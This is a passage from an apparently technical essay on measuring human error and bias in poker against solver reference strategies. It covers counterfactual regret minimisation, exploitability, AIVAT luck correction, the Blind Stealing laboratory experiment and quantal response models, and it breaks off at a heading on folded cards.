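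The researcher can identify familiar positions from the player's own earlier games, then use later games to check whether the player does better in those positions than in others. Using the same games for both steps would exaggerate the benefit of familiarity, because people tend to keep openings in which they happened to win. If the later results in familiar positions are no better than expected from the player's rating, the preference for them is losing the player points and begins to look like a bias.

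Good later results may not be due to familiarity, since a player may have taken up an opening because it suited their style. Looking at games in which the opponent steered play into the familiar position reduces this problem a little. An experiment that randomly assigned players to familiar and unfamiliar positions with the same engine score would be more convincing. The researcher could measure how many points familiarity adds and compare that gain with the points the same players give up when they are free to choose.

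## Computing a reference strategy for poker

In poker, the value of a call depends on which other hands the opponent would have bet in the same way, so a solver (a program that computes a reference strategy) has to work out the play of all the hands together. A chess engine, by contrast, can score every legal move in a position without working out what the player would have done in other positions.

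### Why a hand has no single best action

On the last bet of a simplified poker hand, the pot holds $200. The first player has a very strong hand half the time and a worthless one the other half, and can bet $100 or check. The second player has a medium hand, which beats the worthless hands and loses to the strong ones, and can call a bet or fold. Because the second player cannot tell which kind of hand the first player has, both possibilities belong to one information set, and the second player must respond to both in the same way.

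If the first player bets every strong hand, the value of calling rather than folding depends on how often that player also bluffs by betting a worthless hand.

| Worthless hands bet | Chance that a call wins | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −$100 |
| One third | 25% | $0 |
| All | 50% | +$100 |

The second player sees the same cards and the same bet in every row, but calling is a serious mistake in the first row, makes no difference in the second and is clearly right in the third. To score the call, a researcher has to assume something about how the first player plays hands that they may not hold this time.

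In poker, a range is the set of hands an opponent might have, with the probability of each. Ranges depend on earlier decisions, including decisions about hands that would have taken a different path. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that the best play in one part of a game can therefore depend on strategies in parts that the players never reached. A position after the start of a hand thus has no unique value to store, so nobody can build a tablebase for poker.

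### Equilibrium and exploitability

The usual solution is to choose both players' strategies at once. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the example, the first player bets every strong hand and a third of the worthless ones, and the second player calls two thirds of the time. A call is then worth the same as a fold. A bluff wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two thirds of the time, so it earns nothing on average, the same as checking a worthless hand.

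In any equilibrium, if a player mixes two actions in some situation, the actions have equal value there. Neither action looks like a mistake on its own, so only the proportions can be wrong.

Equilibrium strategies are especially useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game give the first player the same average result, v, called the value of the game. If σ₁* is an equilibrium strategy for the first player, then

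u₁(σ₁*, σ₂) ≥ v for every opposing strategy σ₂

where u₁ is the first player's average result. The opponent cannot push the result below v even if they know the strategy in advance. When players take turns in each seat, the advantage of one seat cancels the disadvantage of the other, so an equilibrium player cannot lose on average. They can still lose over any particular number of hands, and they may win less from a weak opponent than a player who targets that opponent's mistakes.

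Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is v minus the strategy's average result against an opponent who plays the best response to it. The next table gives the first player's average winnings in the example.

| Worthless hands bet | Against the equilibrium caller | Against the best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $133 | $100 | $33 |
| One third | $133 | $133 | $0 |
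| All | $133 | $100 | $33 |

The best reply to a player who never bluffs is to fold every time, and the best reply to one who always bluffs is to call every time. The equilibrium caller calls only some of the time, so it earns no more from these two players than from one who plays perfectly.

Published figures can't always be compared directly because definitions differ. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) averages the gains that a perfect opponent could make against each of the two players' strategies. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) adds them, which doubles the figure for the same pair of strategies.

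### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most strong poker solvers descend from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program improves by playing against itself. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always taking it in a given information set. The method works as follows:

1. Give both players a starting strategy, such as equal probabilities for every action.
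2. For each information set, calculate the value of every action and of the player's current mixture, assuming that the opponent keeps to their current strategy.
3. Subtract the value of the mixture from the value of each action. Weight the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to this information set, and add it to the action's total regret. This weighting leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if they had been trying to get there, hence "counterfactual".
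4. In the next round, choose each action in proportion to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative. If no total is positive, return to equal probabilities.
5. After many rounds, average the strategies from all of them. Rounds in which the player was more likely to reach the information set count for more.

The fourth step is called regret matching. If R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, or zero when the total is negative, the new probability of a is

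σ(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b), summed over all available actions b

Suppose a player can fold, call or raise, and the weight in step 3 is 1 in both of the first two rounds.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Value in round 1 | $0 | $40 | $50 |
| Regret from round 1 | −30 | +10 | +20 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Value in round 2 | $0 | $40 | $10 |
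| Regret from round 2 | −20 | +20 | −10 |
| Total regret | −50 | +30 | +10 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The mixture is worth $30 in round 1, so the regret for raising increases by 50 − 30 = 20 and the regret for calling increases by 10. The player therefore raises twice as often as they call in round 2. The opponent has also adjusted, and a raise now earns only $10. The mixture is now worth $20, and the player shifts back towards calling based on the new regret totals.

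The averaging matters because the current strategies can cycle indefinitely. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player plays too much rock, the opponent shifts to paper, and the first player then shifts to scissors. Ju, Tellier and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference-CFR* that in two-player zero-sum games the average still approaches an equilibrium, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed maximum error takes about four times as many rounds.

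A faster variant, CFR+, resets every negative total to zero. In the example, folding would have a total of 0 after two rounds rather than −50. If folding then turned out to be $20 better than the mixture in round 3, CFR+ would start folding in round 4. Ordinary CFR would not, because its total for folding would still be −30.

### Limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. Stakes are measured in big blinds, the larger of two forced bets that start each hand. The limit version fixes bet sizes and caps the number of raises. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the two-player, or heads-up, form of this version.

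The game has about 319 trillion information sets, or 13.8 trillion after merging those that differ only by swapping suits. CFR+ ran on 200 computers for 68.5 days. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

"Essentially" has a precise meaning here. Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. Results vary by about 5 big blinds per hand (one standard deviation), so the threshold is

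1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

If the strategy's exploitability is below this threshold, a perfect opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of not being ahead after a lifetime of play. By the same calculation, the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

As the dealer, the solution opens by merely calling only 0.06% of the time, which matches the conventional advice against doing so. As the non-dealer, it plays more hands than most people do. This suggests that people fold too often in that seat, although Bowling and colleagues warn that other equilibria may play differently.

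The solution's low exploitability does not guarantee that every recommendation in it is sound. A best reply can exploit a strategy only in situations that the strategy allows to arise. If a person raises with cards that the reference always folds, the exploitability figure does not measure the quality of the reference's advice for the rest of that hand.

### No-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. The game is too large to solve in the same way, so solvers simplify the cards, the bet sizes or both.

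To simplify the cards, a solver groups similar hands into buckets, finds a strategy for the smaller game, and plays every hand in a bucket the same way in the full game. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) tests several ways of sorting hands in a two-player variant with two sets of shared cards. When hands were sorted by their chance of winning, going from 20 buckets to 200 reduced exploitability by 82%. The best method reduced it by 97%. Even with 200 buckets, sorting by a single ranking of hands produced a strategy about 68 times as exploitable as the best method's.

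Poor sorting of hands into buckets can also create false evidence of bias. If a bucket contains two hands that should be played differently, a person who plays both correctly will depart from the reference strategy with at least one of them.

To simplify the betting, a solver allows only a few sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all the player's chips. Kubíček and colleagues point out that this restriction always leaves some worst-case error. People also bet other amounts, so the researcher has to round the bet to an allowed size or solve the situation again with the real one. Kubíček and colleagues avoid a fixed set of sizes by describing a betting strategy as a mixture of bell curves over all possible sizes. Their program, trained on a single graphics processor, played about as well as Slumbot, an updated version of the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition,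 in 2018.

Slumbot computes its strategy in advance using simplified cards and bets. GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, computes its strategy during play and can handle bets of any size. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the program's developers, reports that it beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands in 2022. Strong professionals typically win about 5 per 100. The program is strong enough to serve as a reference for human play, but its winning margin does not measure how far its strategy is from equilibrium.

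Nobody can calculate that distance exactly for the full game. A researcher can look for an opponent who beats the strategy, but this gives only a lower bound, because a better opponent may exist. For situations after the first shared cards are dealt, Wang and colleagues report that the commercial solver they used finds strategies whose distance from equilibrium is at most 0.3% of the pot. In a pot of 20 big blinds, that is up to 0.06 big blinds. This figure can't be compared directly with the one for limit hold'em, which averages over every hand from the deal. A loss of a few hundredths of a big blind is still weak evidence of a human error, because the solver's own error may be as large.

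### Three or more players

With more than two players, CFR no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium. Ju and colleagues note that it converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition. It allows the players' choices to be coordinated and requires only that no player would gain by committing to a different strategy in advance. Even a Nash equilibrium would protect a player less than it does in a two-player game. No opponent can gain by changing strategy alone, but the player can lose if two opponents change together.

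Solvers for several players are nevertheless common. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) describes a GTO Wizard feature that covers the betting before the first shared cards are dealt, with up to nine players. Whether such a solver can serve as a reference depends on how well its strategies perform against strong players. Heads-up games are safer for a study that needs a firm standard.

### References that disagree

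Two equally good references can give different verdicts on the same player. Kuhn poker, a tiny game with a jack, a queen and a king, shows this exactly. Each player receives one card, and there can be only one bet. The first player has an equilibrium strategy for every value of α between 0 and 1/3:

| Card | Decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet at the start | α |
| Queen | Call a bet after checking | 1/3 + α |
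| King | Bet at the start | 3α |

Ju and colleagues ran CFR from many random starting strategies, and it always settled at α = 0.2. Never betting the jack is also perfect play if the player never opens with a bet on the king and calls with the queen a third of the time. A researcher who used α = 0.2 as the reference would wrongly conclude that this player bluffs 20 percentage points too rarely, so the researcher has to judge the three frequencies together.

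Real poker may offer less room to choose among exactly optimal strategies, but it has many strategies that are almost equally good. Preference-CFR finds some of them by multiplying the regret for a favoured action and, if the user allows it, accepting a small loss. Ju and colleagues used it to train an aggressive and a "loose-passive" version of a two-player hold'em program. The table gives each version's opening choices, averaged over all hands. The last column, calculated from Ju and colleagues' match results, gives each version's result against the standard version in thousandths of a big blind per hand when the two alternate seats.

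| Version | Fold | Call | Small raise | Larger raise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 52.7% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Loose-passive | 0.3% | 73.3% | 21.7% | 4.7% | −6 |
| Aggressive | 4.2% | 64.8% | 9.8% | 21.1% | −11 |

The aggressive version loses only about 11 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the standard reference, compared with the 50 thousandths that a strong professional typically wins. But a person who played like the aggressive version would look strongly biased if judged by frequencies alone, because they would make the larger raise a fifth of the time and the standard reference never makes it. These matches do not measure exploitability, and an opponent who studied the aggressive version might win more from it. Still, a researcher who suspects that people raise too much should compare their play with several near-equilibrium references, including one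 trained to favour raising.

### Chips and prize money

In a cash game, each chip is worth a fixed amount of money. In a tournament, players receive prizes according to the order in which they finish, so doubling a stack of chips does not double its value. A reference strategy for tournaments therefore has to be optimised for prizes rather than chips, just as a chess study has to account for games in which a draw is enough for first place.

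The standard conversion is the Independent Chip Model (ICM). It sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for second place, and so on. Suppose three players have 15 chips each, and the prizes are $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. ICM values each stack at $333,333. If one player goes all-in against another and wins, they have 30 of the 45 chips and are sure of at least second prize. Their stack is then worth

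2/3 × $750,000 + 1/3 × $250,000 = $583,333

The winner gains $250,000, while the loser gives up $333,333. If we ignore the forced bets, a player therefore needs a 57% chance of winning to justify the all-in, compared with 50% if only chips mattered. Declining with a 55% chance is too cautious if the solver maximises chips, but correct if it uses ICM. The feature that Pitt describes lets the user choose either standard, so a study has to state which one it used.

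ICM has errors of its own because it considers only stack sizes. It ignores who acts first, who must soon post a forced bet, and the pressure that a player with many chips can put on one who might be eliminated. Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, measured the effect of these omissions in a three-player tournament with the prizes above, where players could only go all-in or fold. They calculated the value of all 946 arrangements of 45 chips from the tournament itself. With equal stacks, the dealer's position was worth $341,568 and the big blind's $322,973, although ICM gives both the same value.

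Replacing ICM with these values changed how often players went all-in by 14% on average, and by 32% for the dealer. The new strategy earned $214 more per hand and did better in 2,433 of 2,838 comparisons. The exact amounts apply only to this simplified tournament, but the results show that a person who departs from an ICM-based solver's strategy may be responding sensibly to their seat, especially when they are the dealer.

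### Removing luck from results

A researcher may also want to know how much a person loses overall to a reference player, but because of luck, measuring this takes a very large number of hands. In a 2015 match of 80,000 hands, four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin that was still only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that removes much of the luck from the measurement.

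AIVAT starts with an estimate of what each situation is worth to a player. After each card is dealt, it compares the new estimate with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. Suppose the last card has a 20% chance of making a player's situation worth $500 and otherwise leaves it worth $50, for an average of $140. If a good card comes and the player wins $400, AIVAT subtracts $360 as luck, leaving $40. If a bad card comes, it adds $90 to the result.

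These corrections average zero, since 0.2 × 360 = 0.8 × 90. They would still average zero if the estimates of $500 and $50 were wrong, as long as the probability of each card was right. Bad estimates remove less luck, but they do not favour either player.

AIVAT also corrects for the decisions of any player whose strategy the researcher knows, because a random choice between betting and checking also adds luck to the results. It averages over the private cards that player might have held, giving more weight to cards that made the player's actions more likely. In no-limit hold'em with one known strategy, these steps reduced the standard deviation of results by more than 68%, so a study needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

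This suits matches between a person and a program. In records of games between people, the researcher knows the odds of the deal but not the players' exact strategies. Correcting for the deal alone reduced the standard deviation by 18% in the same experiments, so reaching the same precision takes about a third fewer hands.

AIVAT can reverse the apparent result of a match. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands against professionals. By chip count, it lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. Using Pluribus's own strategy, AIVAT estimated that Pluribus won 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25.

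The guarantee of fairness holds only if the researcher fixes the value estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead tuned the estimates on the Pluribus hands to make the results vary as little as possible. They did not have access to Pluribus's strategy, so they corrected only for the deal. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because players can only win chips from each other. When they tuned the estimates for one player at a time, they "proved" that each player had both won and lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶³. They know of no published study that made this mistake, and they say that the original Pluribus results were correct.

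Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands whose value estimates are uncertain. On the Pluribus data, this reduced the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with the plain chip count. The reduction was 43% compared with their own unweighted estimates, but those were noisier than the chip count. The weighting can also introduce bias if the uncertain hands tend to be unusually good or bad for one player. They estimate this bias at about 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand in their data, much less than the remaining standard error of 75.

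## Measuring errors when the best play is random

To judge whether someone mixes two actions in the right proportions, a researcher needs many decisions by that person in the same situation, and records of ordinary poker rarely contain enough. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) avoided this problem by using a laboratory game with only two real decisions, which players faced repeatedly.

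### The Blind Stealing game

The deck contains one ace and three kings, and each player receives one card. The first player antes 1 chip and the second antes 2. The first player then either folds, giving up the 3 chips in the pot, or bets 3 more. After a bet, the second player either folds or calls with 2 more. If the second player calls, an ace wins the 8-chip pot, and two kings split it.

Folding an ace is always wrong, so the only choices left are the probability b of betting with a king, which is a bluff, and the probability c of calling with a king.

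A first player with a king knows that the other three cards are an ace and two kings. A bluff loses 3 chips against the ace. Against a king, it gains 1 chip if the opponent calls and 3 if the opponent folds. Compared with folding, a bluff is worth

(1/3)(−3) + (2/3)[c + 3(1 − c)] = 1 − (4/3)c

This is zero when c = 3/4. If the opponent calls less often than that, the first player should bluff with every king, and if the opponent calls more often, with none.

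A second player with a king has to weigh two explanations of a bet. The first player has the ace in a quarter of all deals, and both players have kings in half of them, when the first player bets with probability b. A call loses 2 chips to an ace and gains 2 against a king, so on average it is worth

(2 × b/2 − 2 × 1/4) / (b/2 + 1/4) = (4b − 2) / (2b + 1)

This is zero when b = 1/2. So in equilibrium, the first player bets with a king half the time, and the second player calls with a king three quarters of the time.

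The next table gives the first player's payoff in chips before subtracting the ante, assuming that aces always bet and call.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Probability | Payoff for a bet and a fold | Payoff for a bet and a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | 1/4 | 3 | 5 |
| King | Ace | 1/4 | Never happens | −3 |
| King | King | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |

Folding a king pays 0. The first row contributes (1/4)[3(1 − c) + 5c] = 0.75 + 0.5c to the average. The second contributes −0.75b, and the third contributes (b/2)[3(1 − c) + c] = b(1.5 − c). Together they give

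payoff = 0.75 + 0.5c + b(0.75 − c)

At equilibrium the payoff is 1.125, so the first player comes out an eighth of a chip ahead after paying the ante.

### What the players did

Van Essen and Wooders recruited 34 people who averaged more than four years of poker experience and 42 people with none. All were students, but "students" here means only the second group. Each person played up to 200 hands against one opponent from the same group, alternating seats. Both players started with 100 chips. At the end one of them won $50, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the chips. Every chip was therefore worth 25 cents on average, and risk aversion gave nobody a reason to depart from equilibrium.

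The poker players bet 65.6% of their kings and called with 74.3%. The students bet 69.0% and called with 78.5%. The next table shows, for each half of the match, how many individuals had their own rate differ from equilibrium at the 5% significance level.

| Decision | Equilibrium | Poker players | Individuals who differed | Students | Individuals who differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet a king, hands 1–100 | 50% | 65.5% | 18 of 34 | 72.5% | 30 of 42 |
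| Bet a king, hands 101–200 | 50% | 65.7% | 19 of 34 | 65.3% | 30 of 42 |
| Call with a king, hands 1–100 | 75% | 73.3% | 13 of 34 | 79.9% | 19 of 42 |
| Call with a king, hands 101–200 | 75% | 75.3% | 15 of 34 | 77.0% | 24 of 42 |

If everyone had played the equilibrium, only about two people in each group would have differed from it by chance. The poker players' average calling rate looks almost perfect because opposite errors cancelled out. One player called with a king all 74 times, while another called only 25 times out of 62.

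The students bluffed less in the second half and ended up close to the poker players, who barely changed. Both groups settled near 65%, well above the equilibrium rate.

Van Essen and Wooders report that the poker players were significantly closer to equilibrium than the students over the whole match. The comparison of average bluffing rates is weaker evidence than it appears, because it treats all decisions as independent even though each person made about 75 of them. The poker players' individual bluffing rates ranged from 27% to 96%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. With 34 players, the standard error of their average is about 3 points, so the 3.4-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance in who signed up. The poker players' average was 15.6 points from equilibrium, or about five standard errors, so that gap is much less likely to be due to chance.

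### Three measures of error

As in the earlier example with a $200 pot, we cannot detect over-bluffing from losses to an equilibrium opponent. When c = 0.75, the last term of the payoff formula is zero, so the first player earns 1.125 at any bluffing rate.

People playing against a program that follows its equilibrium strategy have no incentive to find their own equilibrium mixture. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, had people play such a program, and only a minority played their own equilibrium strategy. In the study's zero-sum game, more people came closer to choosing each action equally often.

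Three other measures do register over-bluffing or the failure to punish it:

- **Distance from the equilibrium frequencies** is the simplest. It shows that a strategy differs from the reference, but it treats cheap and expensive departures alike.
- **Exploitability** shows what a departure would cost against the opponent who answers it best. At b = 0.656, the best answer is to call every time, which cuts the first player's payoff to about 1.086. The exploitability is therefore 0.039 chips per hand.
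- **Loss against the actual opponent** is the most a player could have earned against the strategy that the opponent really used, minus what the player's own strategy earned. It detects missed opportunities.

Two errors equally far from equilibrium can differ in exploitability. Against the best reply, a player who bluffs with probability b loses 0.25(b − 0.5) when bluffing too often and 0.75(0.5 − b) when bluffing too rarely. A player who bluffs 34% of the time therefore loses three times as much as one who bluffs 66% of the time, although both are 16 percentage points from equilibrium.

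The next table applies the measures to each group's average rates. The last two columns are in chips per hand.

| Group and decision | Distance from equilibrium | Exploitability | Loss against actual opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker players, bluffing | +15.6 points | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Poker players, calling | −0.7 points | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Students, bluffing | +19.0 points | 0.047 | 0.024 |
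| Students, calling | +3.5 points | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The poker players made their mistakes when bluffing if we measure by distance or exploitability, but when calling if we measure by loss against actual opponents. Players who bluffed too often lost almost nothing by it because their opponents called at nearly the equilibrium rate. Against the average bluffer, calling with a king was worth 0.27 chips more than folding, yet the opponents folded a quarter of the time and so gave up about 0.04 chips per hand.

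This may explain why neither group moved closer to 50%. The missed gain was about 4 chips, or a dollar, over the 100 hands that each person played as second player. Luck moves the result of 100 hands by about 24 chips (one standard deviation), so the second player would hardly notice the missed gain. The first player had almost no losses to learn from.

The measures can differ widely, as they do for one pair of poker players. Player Y in the published data bluffed with 74 of 77 kings, and Z always called. Z was 25 points from equilibrium and had an exploitability of 0.125, but lost nothing against Y, because always calling is the best reply to someone who bluffs that much. Y lost 0.24 chips per hand compared with never bluffing, about twice Y's exploitability of 0.115, because exploitability compares Y only with the guaranteed 1.125, while a player who never bluffed could have earned 1.25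 from Z.

A researcher should calculate each person's exploitability before averaging. The poker players' average calling rate has an exploitability of 0.004, but the average of their individual exploitabilities is about 0.06. Part of the 0.06 is noise, because exploitability is never negative and random variation in either direction raises it. In a sample of this size, people who truly called with three quarters of their kings would appear to have an average exploitability of about 0.02.

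### How many hands a verdict takes

A player goes first in half the hands and holds a king in three quarters of those, so 200 hands give about 75 chances to bluff. The next table shows how often a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect someone whose true bluffing rate is 65%.

| Kings held as first player | Hands played | Chance of detecting 65% bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 100 | 45% |
| 75 | 200 | 75% |
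| 85 | 230 | 80% |
| 113 | 300 | 90% |

These figures use the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. For 80% power, the required number of kings is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)]² / (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 85

Passing the test in one half of the match is therefore weak evidence of equilibrium play. Sixteen poker players passed in the first half, but someone whose true bluffing rate was 65% would also pass more often than not. Distinguishing a rate of 55% from 50% with the same power takes far more data, about 780 kings, or more than 2,000 hands of a game with only two decisions.

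Calling is even harder to measure, because the second player makes a decision only after a bet. Each poker player faced about 58 such decisions with a king, and would have faced even fewer against an opponent who rarely bluffed.

### The right frequency in the wrong order

A player can also mix in the right proportions and still be predictable. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, gives the example of someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. The frequencies are right, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round after that.

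Ganzfried therefore tests frequency and order separately. The order test counts runs, which are unbroken series of the same action. Too few runs mean the player tends to repeat actions, and too many mean the player switches too readily. Ganzfried applied both tests to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. At the 5% level, 36 people failed the frequency test and 210 failed the runs test, compared with about 25 expected by chance on each. Counting actions alone would have missed most of the non-random play.

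In Blind Stealing, the poker player labelled R bet 37 of 80 kings, or 46%, which is close to perfect. With those totals, a random sequence would contain about 41 runs, but R's contained 17. R bluffed 72% of the time in the first half of the match and 16% in the second. An opponent who noticed could have called every bet early on and folded every king later.

In each group and seat, R was unusual enough for roughly one person in ten to fail the runs test at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. Van Essen and Wooders compare this with an earlier experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 30% failed. They suggest that alternating between seats made it harder for their players to fall into a pattern.

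Opponents also could not see some of the remaining patterns. The runs test uses only hands with a king, but the opponent sees all the bets and folds, including bets made with randomly dealt aces. When Van Essen and Wooders tested these visible sequences for each group and seat as a whole, they could not reject randomness at the 5% level. A researcher studying how people think should use the kings-only sequence, while one studying how much an opponent could win should use the visible one.

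### Exploiting an opponent on purpose

A departure from equilibrium may be a deliberate response to a weak opponent. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, the former professional Igor Kurganov says that he adjusts to an opponent's mistakes, which makes him exploitable, and that he adjusts less against players as good as himself.

The gains can be large. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to use its memory of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a small research version of poker, it won about 1 big blind per hand from a set of deliberately flawed programs. A similar program without this memory, trained only against versions of itself, won about half as much. A researcher who ranked the two by their distance from equilibrium in these games could easily place the program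 that won less above the one that won more.

If players are exploiting their opponents rather than following a fixed habit, their choices should change with the opponent's. The published counts for Blind Stealing allow a rough check. Eight poker players faced opponents who bluffed more than 80% of the time, and eight faced opponents who bluffed less than half the time. The best reply was to always call in the first case and never call in the second. On average, the first eight called with 78% of their kings and the second eight with 74%.

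The bluffers adjusted no better. They should have bluffed more against people who called too rarely, but on average they bluffed 64% of the time against those opponents and 68% of the time against people who called too often. Deliberate exploitation therefore explains little of the variation between these players. Averages over a whole match could still hide adjustments that lasted only a few dozen hands.

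The callers could have been careful and still responded little to heavy bluffers. The second player sees the opponent's card only after calling, and otherwise has to judge from how often the opponent bets. A first player who bluffs 65.6% of the time bets on 74% of all hands, compared with 62.5% in equilibrium, and that difference is hard to notice in 100 hands.

Shachat and Swarthout (2003) measured this ability directly in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* They had 102 students play 200 rounds of a simpler game against a computer that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The students did not know they were playing a computer. They generally raised their earnings when the computer's probabilities were more than 15 percentage points from equilibrium, but some students in one of the two roles missed deviations of more than 30 points. There was little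 to gain when the probabilities were closer to equilibrium. The average bluffer in Blind Stealing was about 16 points from equilibrium, although the threshold may differ in a game with hidden cards.

Even a player who spots a weakness may exploit it only partly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) reviews methods that let programs exploit an opponent while limiting how much they could lose if they have misjudged that opponent. A person who reasons this way might call with a king 85% of the time against a heavy bluffer, which is neither the equilibrium rate nor the best reply.

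### Quantal response equilibrium

Random error by both players might also explain over-bluffing. In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose by quantal response, so the value of each action depends on the other player's equally noisy choices. Applying the formula for quantal response to the values of bluffing and calling gives

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 4c/3)))

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4b − 2)/(2b + 1)))

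Each equation depends on the other, so the researcher has to solve them together. As before, a larger λ means fewer errors.

| λ | Bluffing | Calling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 53% |
| 3 | 61% | 64% |
| 10 | 55% | 73% |
| 23 | 52% | 75% |
| No errors | 50% | 75% |

Noise does produce over-bluffing, because callers who make errors fold too many kings, which makes bluffing profitable. But the bluffing rate peaks at about 61%, and only when the calling rate is far below 75%. No single value of λ gives the poker players' rates of 66% bluffing and 74% calling, let alone the students' 69% and 78%. Giving each seat its own λ can reproduce the poker players' averages, but only with a λ of about 67 for the first player and about 4 for the second, which is hard to believe when the same people alternated between the seats. Even separate values cannot reproduce the students' averages,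 because bluffing above 50% requires calling below 75%.

Van Essen and Wooders fitted the model to each pair anyway and found an average λ of 23.2 for the poker players and 9.5 for the students. They interpret this as a sign that poker players make smaller errors. That may be true, but at a λ of 23 the model predicts a bluffing rate of 52%, so the estimate comes from a model that doesn't reproduce the main feature of the data.

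They also tried adding tastes to an equilibrium without errors. If the second player especially dislikes calling and then seeing an ace, the first player bluffs more. To raise the bluffing rate to 65%, the dislike must be equivalent to losing 0.6 chips, or 15 cents, each time this happens, which they consider implausibly large.

If the first player likes betting, the equilibrium bluffing rate stays at 50% but the calling rate rises, because the second player has to call more often to make the first player indifferent about bluffing again. A researcher who assumes equilibrium would therefore look for the first player's taste for betting in the second player's calling rate. If the second player does not adjust, the first player bluffs more instead. The nearly correct calling rate and excessive bluffing fit this explanation better than the equilibrium one, but they do not prove it.

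More flexible models fit better, partly because they rule out less. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2019) lets the amount of error vary between stages of a game, but tests the poker version only on simulated players. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) also allows the two players' choices to be correlated. Its model fits human play in twelve games much better than ordinary quantal response equilibrium does. In a game with two actions per player, however, the model has four adjustable numbers, while three numbers are enough to describe the frequencies of all four outcomes exactly.

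Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, point out that without strong assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any outcome of a single game. They therefore compare games that differ only in their payoffs. If the errors follow the same distribution in each game, a player with two actions should choose an action more often when its advantage over the other grows. In their experiment, the pooled data violated the general form of this condition, but for more than half of the individuals they could not reject it.

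Comparisons across games have not settled which model best describes human play. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst and that quantal response equilibrium and three other models did about equally well. In a reply with the same title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg concluded that models in which players respond to a small sample of past play or payoffs do better than quantal response equilibrium.

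The direction of the bluffing error also changes between games. *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (Rapoport, Erev and colleagues, 1997) tested 30 pairs of people in three games where only one player had private information. The informed players bluffed too rarely, and their opponents called too often. A general taste for bluffing cannot explain both experiments. To find out whether the excess bluffing in Blind Stealing comes from the players or the payoffs, a researcher would have to change the antes and bet sizes and see whether the same people still bluff too much.

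## Inferring bias when cards and beliefs are hidden

Van Essen and Wooders could count every bluff in Blind Stealing because they knew both players' cards in every hand. Records of ordinary poker usually omit the cards that players folded, and they don't include what the players believed. A solver accounts for the fact that players can't see their opponents' cards, but it cannot recover the folded hands or the beliefs.

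### Folded cards

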